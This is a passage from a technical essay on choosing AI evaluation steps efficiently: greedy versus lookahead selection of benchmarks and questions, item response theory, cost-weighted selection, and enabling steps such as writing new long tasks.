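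The percentages make greedy selection look slightly better than it is, because both totals count each selected benchmark as perfectly predicting itself. The R² formula corrects for this. On MTEB, where greedy selection fell furthest short of the best explained variance, the gap was 2.3% of a total that cannot exceed 56. Averaged over the 53 unselected benchmarks, that is a difference of at most 0.024 in R², assuming the estimated correlations are right.

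The same calculation gives a limit of 0.024 for MERGED. There, maximising explained variance instead of mutual information raised R² by 0.128 with five benchmarks, so the target clearly mattered more than the search. On MTEB, changing the target raised R² by only 0.023, and better search might have helped about as much.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Facility location has diminishing returns, so picking benchmarks one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. This guarantee doesn't cover explained variance, which lacks diminishing returns because one benchmark can help a regression remove an irrelevant part of another's score. On the four main tables, between 10% and 14% of the candidates' gains grew after a pick.

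The *submodularity ratio*, γ, measures how far such effects could mislead a greedy evaluator. For a group of benchmarks, it compares the sum of their separate gains with the gain from adding them all at once, and takes the lowest such ratio over the relevant groups. If two benchmarks would add 0.3 and 0.4 separately but 1.0 together, the ratio for that pair is 0.7. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to reach a share of the best value equal to

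1 − e^(−γ)

For sets of two, Smola found average ratios from 0.71 on BenchPress to 0.91 on MMLU, which guarantee between 51% and 60%.

Greedy selection probably does so much better than its guarantee because many different sets are almost equally good. On MERGED, the five-benchmark sets chosen by facility location and by explained variance share only 21% of their benchmarks, but their R² does not differ significantly.

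Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reach a similar conclusion with a different predictor. They collected 23% of the possible scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks and predicted the missing ones from two underlying dimensions. At each step, they added the benchmark that most reduced the prediction error itself. Five benchmarks chosen this way predicted the models' known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A more exhaustive search gave the same or nearly the same results.

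The 3.93-point error is optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured it on the same scores they used to choose the benchmarks, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier. With five known scores, the median error was 4.83 points, but they picked those five at random, so the test does not show how well the greedy choice works on new models.

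More searching is also unlikely to make up for a poor target. Smola tried a randomised version of greedy selection for mutual information because it has a better theoretical guarantee. It predicted no better, but it also found sets with less mutual information, so the trial is inconclusive. The rank correlation of 0.29 on MMLU is stronger evidence, because sets with more mutual information were only slightly more likely to give good predictions.

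### What a planner can reply

Planners can object that Smola's study leaves out most of what they hope to gain, which is the value of adapting to results. He searches over fixed sets, which can find useful combinations of benchmarks but cannot measure that value. In his model, the unexplained share v(j | A) depends on which benchmarks the evaluator has run but not on the scores, so no result can change which benchmark is best to run next. The same is true of Huan and Marzouk's problem with readings proportional to θ.

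The model also does not capture the kind of combination in the two-run example, where an evaluator compares an AI system's behaviour in a test-like prompt and an ordinary one. The two results together determine the answer, but each is uncorrelated with it, and a linear regression on both explains none of its variance. An evaluator who measured value by explained variance would therefore miss this combination even after trying every pair.

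The candidates are also all existing benchmarks, so running one never makes another possible or cheaper, the way building equipment or training staff might. The finding that greedy selection comes within a few percent of the best set applies to overlapping tests that are ready to run, where the theory of diminishing returns would lead us to expect it.

Finally, a set can be nearly optimal according to the estimated correlations and still predict badly. For explained variance with five benchmarks, actual R² was 0.001 below the forecast on MMLU but 0.116 below it on MERGED. Most of the gap on MERGED arose because the held-out models had no scores on some of the selected benchmarks. This problem doesn't favour planning over greedy selection, because a more thorough search would rely on the same correlations.

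A planner also has to choose a target, the terminal value R(belief), before starting. If that value rewards information that does not help answer the evaluator's question, even an exact solution will favour the wrong tests.

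## What greedy question selection saves on language model tests

An evaluator who chooses single questions from a bank of thousands can respond to every answer, unlike Smola's, who chose whole benchmarks and could not respond to a model's scores along the way. Several recent studies choose questions greedily and save a great deal compared with asking random ones. A planner would need to save even more than these greedy methods do.

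### The loop with numbers

Suppose the evaluator already knows each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from other models' answers. The evaluator's initial belief about a new model's ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the Fisher information of four questions, a²p(1 − p), at the estimated ability before each step.

| Question | a | b | Step 1 (estimate 0) | Step 2 (estimate 0.49) | Step 3 (estimate 0.25) |
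|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | **0.56** | Already run | Already run |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.78** | Already run |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.54** |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The evaluator runs question A first, and the model answers correctly. The most probable ability rises to 0.49, which makes the harder question B the most informative. The model gets B wrong, the estimate falls to 0.25, and the evaluator runs C. A correct answer to C raises the estimate to 0.57.

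The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the initial belief. It falls from 1 to 0.82, then to 0.68 and 0.59. If the stopping rule requires a standard error of 0.3, the evaluator needs more questions that match the model's ability: about nine if they discriminate as well as B, or about 15 if they discriminate as well as A.

### Savings over random questions

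Five studies compare this loop, or a close variant of it, with random questions and fixed subsets. None compares it with a planned sequence, so any argument for or against lookahead has to be based on how much room for improvement their results leave.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 versions of each model saved during training. They estimated the properties of the questions from the answers of 102 other models. To check validity, they ranked the saved versions using a few questions from one benchmark, then compared that ranking with the versions' ranking by accuracy on a second benchmark of the same skill. The table shows the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

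| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, scored by accuracy | Random questions, scored by estimated ability | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty greedily selected questions did slightly better than 500 random ones scored by accuracy. But at every test length, more than half of the improvement came from the scoring method, which gives credit according to a question's difficulty and discrimination. Greedy selection did more to reduce noise. With 100 questions, a measure of how much scores fluctuated from one saved version of a model to the next was 6.1 for greedy selection and 17.8 for random questions scored the same way.

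Greedy selection also avoids most faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually does little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a greedy set.

A planner could improve little on the results in the greedy column. Going from 50 questions to 500 lowers the average difference in rank by only 0.5, and a better choice of 50 is unlikely to help more than adding 450 questions.

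*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that uses questions calibrated on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS gives each model at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error falls below a target, instead of after a fixed number of questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with a bank of 5,600 questions, it needed 41 on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average difference was 0.064 with 48 questions, compared with 0.103 for 100 random ones.

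The gain was smaller on WinoGrande, another reasoning test, where ATLAS had an error of 0.155 with 70 questions and random selection had an error of 0.167 with 100. A fixed subset from earlier research did about as well as ATLAS, with an error of 0.152, but used 133 questions.

With looser precision targets, the tests on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA ended at the 30-question minimum, and the errors were only slightly higher. A better question order could not have shortened those tests.

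### Adaptive tests and fixed subsets

A fixed subset is easier to use because every model answers the same questions. If it did as well as an adaptive test, there would be little reason to update after each answer, let alone plan several questions ahead.

In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) compared the two on tasks such as translation and summarising, where outputs are scored between 0 and 1 rather than marked right or wrong. In each trial, they calibrated the questions on 17 models and ranked four others, with a budget equal to the cost of about 20 questions per model. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

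The adaptive test reached 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a fixed subset of the most discriminating questions and 0.62 for random questions. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 88%, 86% and 81% of pairs in the right order, respectively. The adaptive test and the fixed subset each did best on four of the nine combinations of benchmark and scoring method.

Adapting helped more when Balkır and colleagues ranked three models from developers whose models they had left out of the calibration. The adaptive test averaged 0.76 and the fixed subset 0.63. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but on both versions of TruthfulQA its ranking was closer to the reverse order than to the correct one. Three models make only three pairs, so individual results are volatile.

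The adaptive test used only 2% of the questions in a full evaluation, not counting calibration. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the saving makes up for calibration only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to six safety benchmarks, where "ability" here means a tendency to respond safely. The table shows how closely the ranking of ten held-out models matched their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match. Greedy selection also builds the fixed subset, adding at each step the question that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models.

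| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions run | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

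For the first five benchmarks, the number of questions is the fewest the adaptive test needed to reach 0.90. On AIR-Bench, six questions were enough, a saving of 99.9%. The fixed subset was never more than 0.05 below the adaptive test, so most of the gain came from knowing which questions are informative in general.

On HarmBench, random questions did as well as either method. On SafetyBench, random questions did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 questions, although the adaptive test was ahead when the budget was only 19. Spagliardi and colleagues had SafetyBench results for only 29 models and held out ten, so they had to estimate the discrimination and difficulty of more than 11,000 questions from the other 19. Some estimates of discrimination were probably far too high, and a rule that favors high discrimination picks those questions first. This can't be the whole explanation, because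 the problem was smaller on WMDP, which had the same number of models.

When Spagliardi and colleagues required the fixed subset to draw equally from four difficulty levels, its agreement on SafetyBench rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Without this requirement, a planner who trusted the same estimates would probably have made the same mistakes as the greedy evaluator.

### Predicting performance on tasks the model has not attempted

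The studies so far mostly estimate a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to some of that benchmark's questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) pursues the harder goal of predicting a model's accuracy on tasks from which it has answered no questions.

The researchers built a dataset called WILD, which contains 65 AI models' answers to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including school mathematics, chemistry, coding and reading comprehension. In each trial, they fitted their statistical model to the answers of 55 AI models and treated the other ten as new. The evaluator could ask a new model questions from 16 tasks and had to predict its accuracy on 112 others. They repeated this for 20 random splits of the AI models.

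After 16 adaptively chosen questions, the predictions for the 112 tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against the model's accuracy on 128 held-out questions from the task, which is a noisy measurement. An evaluator who knew that a model's true success rate on a task was 50% would still be off by about 3.5 points on average.

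Only the new models had not seen these tasks. The 55 calibration models had answered questions from all of them, and the method needs those answers to learn which abilities each task requires. As in Smola's study, the evaluator can't use the method to predict performance on a completely new test.

### A criterion for several abilities

Krumdick and colleagues describe each model by three abilities instead of one. The first is a general ability that affects every question. The chance of a correct answer is

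p = σ(a(k·θ − b))

where θ is now a list of abilities and k is a list of weights showing how much the question depends on each. The Fisher information of a question becomes a matrix, a²p(1 − p)kkᵀ, so the evaluator needs a rule for comparing matrices. A question about algebra and a question about history reduce different kinds of uncertainty, and which is better depends on what the evaluator wants to predict.

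*V-optimality* chooses the question that most reduces the total uncertainty of the predictions. Let C be the covariance matrix of the evaluator's belief about the abilities. Up to a constant, the prediction for target question j has a variance of aⱼ²kⱼᵀCkⱼ on the log-odds scale, the scale on which abilities and difficulties add up. If M is the sum of aⱼ²kⱼkⱼᵀ over all the target questions, asking a question with weights k reduces the total variance by

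s = w a² cᵀMc / (1 + w a² kᵀc), where c = Ck and w = p(1 − p)

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict ten answers. Eight depend only on general ability and two only on mathematical ability. The evaluator's belief has a variance of 0.5 for general ability and 1 for mathematical ability, so the total variance is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 6. The evaluator can ask one more question, with a = 1 and an even chance of a correct answer.

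A general question would lower the first variance from 0.5 to 0.44 and reduce the total by 0.44. A mathematical question would lower the second variance from 1 to 0.8 and reduce the total by 0.40. V-optimality therefore selects the general question. Expected information gain selects the mathematical question, which provides 0.16 bits compared with 0.08 for the general one. The choices differ because expected information gain does not account for how many of the target answers depend on each ability. Both rules plan the same number of questions ahead and differ only in what they optimise.

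Modeling three abilities instead of one helped mainly in longer tests. With fixed sets of fewer than 32 questions, a one-ability model using ordinary Fisher information did about as well. With 128 adaptive questions, the three-ability model had lower error on every task. Adaptive selection did better than fixed sets at every budget except the largest.

### Dividing information by cost

Questions in WILD differ greatly in length. An average question about repairing faulty tables costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each question's score by the average number of tokens the calibration models used to read and answer it.

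In the example above, suppose the general question comes with a long passage and uses 1,200 tokens, while the mathematical question uses 120. Their scores per thousand tokens are 0.37 and 3.3, so the evaluator now asks the mathematical question.

This reduced the number of tokens needed to bring the error down to 7 points by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Most of the token savings beyond those from adaptive selection therefore came from a single division, with no lookahead.

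Simply asking the cheapest questions did much worse, although choosing the cheapest subjects first had worked well in Smola's trial on MMLU. The cost-aware rule selected many more questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from MMLU's miscellaneous subject, where an answer takes about 120 tokens in total. It mostly skipped other cheap tasks because they were less informative.

Choosing by gain per unit of cost can fail badly when one expensive test would use up most of the budget. That should be a smaller problem for language model tests, because a single question usually uses only a small part of the budget.

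The savings may not carry over to the newest systems. WILD leaves out models that reason at length before answering, and the length of that reasoning can change the cost of a question. In a small check with 16 tasks, Krumdick and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reasoning. WILD also consists mainly of short questions with clear answers, so it provides little evidence about tasks that take an agent hours.

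Planning might reach a given error with fewer questions, but it can't lower the error much. An extra 112 questions improved the predictions by only about a point, and a better choice of the first 16 would probably improve them by less.

### Choosing among whole capabilities

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) apply greedy selection to whole capabilities rather than single questions. They used a language model to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and to write 8,529 problems for them. Testing one capability takes about 109 problems, so a poorly chosen capability wastes much more testing than a poorly chosen question.

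The method assumes that a model will do about equally well on similar capabilities. A text encoder turns each capability's description into a point, with similar descriptions close together. A *Gaussian process* then predicts the score at every point from the scores at nearby points, and gives a variance that measures how uncertain each prediction is. The evaluator first tests a couple of random capabilities, then repeatedly tests one more and updates the predictions.

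Afkanpour and colleagues describe two rules that choose the next capability by looking one step ahead. The first picks the capability with the largest variance. Like entropy in Smola's study, it can favour an isolated capability that helps predict little else. The second picks the capability that would most reduce the average variance over the whole range, which is closer to Smola's explained variance.

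As in Smola's model, the variances in a Gaussian process with fixed settings don't depend on the scores, so planning different tests for different scores would gain almost nothing. The scores can change the order of testing only if the settings change when the evaluator refits the model. If the noise is independent, the first rule also has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection holds.

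### Why lookahead should add little here

Information from separate questions adds up, so two questions about one ability provide about the same total information in either order. A large bank also contains many nearly interchangeable questions. ATLAS relies on this when it chooses at random among the five most informative questions to avoid always using the same few. And since every question is available from the start, answering one never makes another possible or cheaper to ask.

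The evaluator can estimate the most that planning could save. Suppose all the questions have a = 1 and the bank contains one at every difficulty. Then no question can provide more than 0.25 units of information, and the greedy evaluator gets less than that only when a wrong ability estimate makes it choose a question that is too easy or too hard. If the question's difficulty differs from the true ability by d, the question loses roughly d²/4 of its information.

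On average, d² equals the variance of the evaluator's belief, which is about 1/(1 + n/4) after n questions. The next question then loses about 1/(4 + n) of its value, which is a quarter for the first question and 2% for the fiftieth. The losses add up to the value of about three questions over a 50-question test and about four over a 200-question test. An evaluator who knew the model's ability from the start would save only that many questions, so a planner, who still has to learn the ability, can't save more.

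Most of the loss comes from poor early estimates. Lookahead could help somewhat more in a real question bank where discrimination varies, since the evaluator could save the most discriminating questions for later, as in a-stratified testing.

Calibration errors can matter more than this. When Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that if no calibration model could answer certain questions, the statistical model assigns them all the same difficulty. An evaluator testing a stronger model soon reaches those questions and has no good way to choose among them, even by planning ahead.

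### Several abilities and the cost of switching

When a test measures several abilities, a question can be valuable mainly for what it adds to other questions. Suppose the evaluator wants to measure mathematical ability, but the only mathematics questions are long word problems that depend equally on mathematics and reading. Pure reading questions are also available. If the two abilities are independent and both start with a variance of 1, a reading question alone provides no information about mathematical ability. But after the model has failed some word problems, a reading question helps show whether reading was the cause.

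Here the greedy evaluator finds the useful combination, though it missed a similar one in the two-run example. Assume every question has a = 1 and an even chance of a correct answer. The evaluator starts with word problems because they have some value from the beginning. After four of them, a reading question is worth exactly as much as a fifth word problem. With a budget of ten questions, the evaluator asks seven word problems and three reading questions, which is the best possible split.

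Greedy selection won't always do this well. In Li, Gibbons and Ročková's tests of several human abilities, the trained policy needed slightly fewer questions.

Lookahead helps more when switching tasks takes a long time. Testing a different robot skill, for example, may require staff to rearrange a room first. Suppose each one-minute trial of the current skill provides about 0.02 bits and each trial of another skill would provide 0.1 bits, but switching takes ten minutes. A greedy evaluator compares the gain per minute, which is 0.02 bits for staying and 0.1/11 ≈ 0.009 bits for switching, and so never switches. If the gains stay roughly constant, half an hour of testing the current skill yields 0.6 bits, while switching immediately leaves time for 20 trials of the other skill, which yield 2 bits.

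Short questions rarely need this kind of setup. Agent tasks need it more often because each may require its own software, accounts and simulated network. An evaluator can often remove the problem by scoring a block of trials and its setup as one option. In the robot example, a block of 20 trials yields 2 bits in 30 minutes, or 0.067 bits per minute, so the greedy evaluator would choose it.

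## Steps that pay only by making later evaluations possible

Preparing for an evaluation can take several steps. To find out whether a system can do a month of engineering work, an evaluator may have to write the task, build a simulated workplace for it and pay experts to attempt it before the system's first run. Each of these is an *enabling step*, which makes a later evaluation possible or cheaper but gives the evaluator no information about the system.

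*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves that a rule that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, however many, can incur arbitrarily large losses when the cheapest route includes steps whose only value is making later ones possible. The paper is about automated science, where such a step might be building a microscope, but the argument applies to AI evaluation with little change.

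### One weak test and a chain of builds

In their problem, the evaluator starts from even odds and wants to answer a yes-or-no question with 95% confidence at the lowest expected cost. A weak test is always available, costs 1, and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2, where γ is small. An exact test also costs 1 and always gives the right answer, but the evaluator can run it only after completing a chain of builds in order. Every build succeeds whatever the answer is, so its outcome provides no information.

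Suppose the chain has two builds that cost 3 each, and γ is 0.02, so the weak test is right 51% of the time. Making both builds and running the exact test costs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.

The weak test takes far longer. Each result moves the log-odds by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. They have to reach ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, so the evaluator needs about 74 more results on one side than on the other. The right answer gains on the wrong one by only 0.02 results per test on average. An approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald gives the expected number of tests as

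(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) / [γ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))]

where ε is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The numerator is the average log-odds in favour of the truth when testing stops, and the factor 1 − 2ε allows for the runs that stop at the wrong answer. The denominator is the average progress per test. The result is 2.65/0.0008, or about 3,300 tests, which is more than 470 times the cost of building.

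A greedy evaluator takes the expensive route anyway. The weak test has an expected gain of 0.0003 bits at a cost of 1, while the first build has zero gain at a cost of 3. So the evaluator runs the weak test, barely updates the belief, and faces the same comparison again.

Looking further ahead helps only if the horizon reaches the exact test. Suppose the evaluator looks d steps ahead and the chain has d + 1 builds. Hassoon and Dredze compare the first build with an imaginary action that costs the same and does nothing. After either one, the evaluator has d − 1 steps left, too few to finish the chain and run the exact test. Only the weak test can give informative results in those steps, and its results are the same in both cases. A rule that scores an action by its cost and the results obtainable within d steps must therefore give the build and the imaginary action the same score.

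Running the weak test at once scores higher than wasting money first, so it also scores higher than building. The evaluator runs it, the chain is no shorter than before, and the first build never happens. (The proof uses one more build than it needs. With d builds, the exact test would be action d + 1 and already out of reach.)

The theorem follows from these two costs. For any horizon and any ratio, there is a version of the problem in which the rule's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by that ratio. The chain is long enough that the rule misses the cheaper route, and the weaker the available test, the more the evaluator loses by missing it. If the weak test were right 50.1% of the time, testing directly would take about 331,000 runs, while the other route would still cost 7. If it were right about 73% of the time, a lead of three results would be enough, and testing directly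 would be cheaper than building.

The greedy guarantee of 63% does not apply here because it assumes that every test is available from the start. The loss here can be unlimited. Ordinary tests that are informative only together can also cause an unlimited loss if the alternative is weak enough.

In some versions of the problem, the evaluator never reaches 95% confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weak test has a hidden flaw that reverses what it measures in every run. Repeating the test then can't make the evaluator more than 90% confident.

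Choosing an occasional action at random would eventually start the chain. Hassoon and Dredze argue that this doesn't limit the loss either, because the list of options may contain many useless builds. They only sketch the proof.

### Estimating the cost of what is missing

Their alternative, CG-Plan, is a planner that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. The estimate has two parts:

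h = h_cap + h_exp

The first part, h_cap, is the cost of the cheapest set of builds still needed to answer the question. The second, h_exp, is the remaining distance in log-odds divided by the greatest progress per unit of cost possible with any test once the builds are complete.

In the example, h_cap starts at 6, and h_exp is zero because an exact test covers any distance at once. The estimate of 6 is slightly below the true cost of 7 because it is deliberately optimistic, assuming that builds succeed and tests give decisive results. CG-Plan uses the same formula to estimate the cost of the direct route at about 3,700. This is above Wald's figure because the formula doesn't allow for runs that stop at the wrong answer. CG-Plan then keeps the cheaper of the two routes.

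CG-Plan scores each action by adding the action's cost to the estimate for the position it leads to, then chooses the action with the lowest score. The first build scores 3 + 3 = 6. The weak test scores about 1 + 6 = 7, because both builds would still remain, so CG-Plan chooses the build. It gets h_cap from a list of the builds each test requires, so it doesn't need to simulate long sequences of actions, and the length of the chain doesn't matter.

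Hassoon and Dredze tested CG-Plan on simulated logic circuits. The evaluator can read a circuit's outputs cheaply but must answer a question about a component deep inside, which affects those outputs only faintly. Reading that component takes two tools, which cost 3 each to build, and the second requires the first. Over 100 randomly generated circuits with a budget of 30, CG-Plan answered correctly every time at a mean cost of 9.2. Greedy information gain could also have built the tools but never did, and it ran out of money in all 100 circuits before reaching the confidence target.

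The size of the budget accounts for part of this contrast. Hassoon and Dredze also tried a rule that acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the test that best separates the two leading hypotheses. With a budget of 300, it reached the target in every circuit, mostly by reading outputs, but used 11 to 19 times as much of the budget as CG-Plan. When the outputs carried a quarter of the signal, the same rule failed in all 30 trials, even with the larger budget.

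With a stronger signal, the advantage of planning disappeared. Greedy selection's success rate rose from 0% to 41% when the signal doubled, and to 100% when it quadrupled. At still higher strengths, greedy selection used only about 3 units of budget, somewhat less than CG-Plan. At intermediate strengths, CG-Plan sometimes built tools that a fully informed planner would have skipped. A version of CG-Plan that didn't compare the two routes always built both tools, and used 9.2 units on problems that the full version solved with 4.1.

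In every circuit tried, a planner with a horizon of H steps succeeded when the chain had fewer than H builds and failed otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hassoon and Dredze programmed the planner to start building only if the decisive reading was within its horizon, and the boundary follows almost directly from that rule. The amount of search a longer horizon requires is more informative. With 11 possible actions, an exhaustive search examined 135 positions per decision at a horizon of two steps, 1,571 at three and 18,661 at four.

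General-purpose search can find the chain with less work than that. Hassoon and Dredze used UCT, a standard method that samples random continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The table shows how many continuations UCT had to simulate before each action to reach the target in at least nine of ten circuits.

| Tools required | Useless tools at each level | Simulations per action | Steps of simulation per action |
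|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 300 | 2,643 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,000 | 11,471 |
| 5 | 2 | 3,000 | 30,486 |

CG-Plan needed only 11 to 19 evaluations of its formula per action. The difference in elapsed time was much smaller, partly because UCT and CG-Plan both first had to calculate how informative each test was. In the four-tool problem, UCT took 0.7 seconds per action and CG-Plan took 0.4, a difference that would hardly matter to an evaluator whose tests take hours. Searching too little was a more serious problem. With 100 simulations per action in the same problem, UCT built all four tools in every circuit but never used them well enough to reach the target.

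Both methods also received the full list of which tools unlock which tests. Without it, neither method would give a reason to start building. An evaluator who suspects that better tooling would help, but doesn't know which tooling, has a harder problem than any in these experiments.

Hassoon and Dredze say they constructed these problems to expose a weakness. They did not show that long chains of enabling steps are common in real research, and they suggest checking the history of past discoveries to see whether they are. For AI evaluation, the closest available evidence is about what evaluators have to do before their tests become informative.

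### Token budgets and weak tests

Token limits can make an existing test almost as uninformative as the weak test in the example. AISI ran agents on its cybersecurity tasks with different token limits and found that they solved around 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. It also estimated each system's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable systems, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

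Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit also distorts comparisons over time. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. When AISI published results based on the lower limit, it warned that they understated what frontier models could do.

Repeating a run under the same token limit may not help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that when extra tokens seem to make no difference, the cause may be either the system or the way the evaluator set up the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do a task, and an 80% chance that a capable system would always need more tokens than the limit allows. Even endless failures would lower the first probability only to 44%. As with the weak test with a hidden flaw, the evaluator could repeat the test forever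 without reaching the required confidence.

However, raising the limit usually isn't an enabling step, because the longer run is available from the start and the evaluator learns from it as soon as it ends. Twenty runs of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If no system can finish the task with less than 30 million, a greedy evaluator who knows this gives the short runs a value of zero and chooses the long one without looking ahead. An evaluator who doesn't know this, or who never lists the long run as an option, will mistakenly choose the short runs however far ahead they plan.

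*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. But new models also solved new tasks, and these were hard to predict from limited data. An evaluator could therefore use short runs to decide whether a model is a clear advance, then use long runs to see which new tasks it can do.

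More tokens also help little on some tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

### When the existing tasks are too easy

Building new tasks is much closer to Hassoon and Dredze's chain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

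A system near this ceiling passes most of the tasks, so another run adds little information. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. When a system's time horizon is longer than almost all of the tasks, more runs on those tasks can't settle which analysis is right.

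To raise the ceiling, an evaluator has to write longer tasks, make sure a computer or an expert can score them, and measure how long they take people. This work reveals nothing about a new system until the system attempts the tasks. METR usually pays skilled professionals to work on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each measurement of a 40-hour task therefore takes at least a working week of an expert's time, and an attempt adds nothing to the average if the expert gives up.

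METR has since taken these steps. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the results useful, which suggests that evaluators can't yet hand this work to AI systems. Even after the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

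Timing people on the tasks is also useful for systems that METR has already tested, because better human data would change their estimated time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

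How much a greedy evaluator would value a step depends on when it is done. Before any system has attempted a task, timing people on it provides no information about a system's time horizon. Once the runs are complete, the same timing is immediately useful, because the evaluator needs it to interpret the results. An evaluator with a rough guess at the human time could run the system first, then time people precisely only on the tasks where doing so would change the estimate most.

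### Steps that enable and inform

Preparation for an AI evaluation often includes trial runs, which also provide information about the system. METR first sets up access to a new model, a step that reveals almost nothing about what the model can do. It then tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The trials on the development set are themselves small evaluations. METR starts roughly 1,000 runs on the main tasks only after these steps. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

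The table separates what an evaluator learns about the system during each kind of preparation from what the preparation makes possible.

| Step | Information about the system along the way | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access and test environments | Almost none | Any run at all |
| Improving an agent's tools and prompts | Results of trial runs | A score closer to the system's full ability |
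| Collecting examples and fine-tuning the system | Little until the evaluator tests the tuned system | A check on whether the earlier score was too low |
| Writing new long tasks | None until the system attempts them | Measurement above the old ceiling |
| Timing experts on tasks | None before the system's runs, some afterwards | Comparison with human working time |
| Recruiting volunteers for a study with human participants | None until the sessions begin | A measure of how much the system helps people |

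Fine-tuning may be the clearest chain in the table. The evaluator collects examples and trains the system on them, two steps with almost no gain, before running the informative test. Recruitment can take just as many steps if the evaluator has to get approval for the study and train the volunteers before the first session.

Hassoon and Dredze leave open how much an evaluator can lose when a build also provides some information. In their problem, even a little information would change the greedy choice. If each build costing 3 also gave a hint about the answer that was right 52% of the time, it would provide more information per unit of cost than the weak test, so a greedy evaluator would start building.

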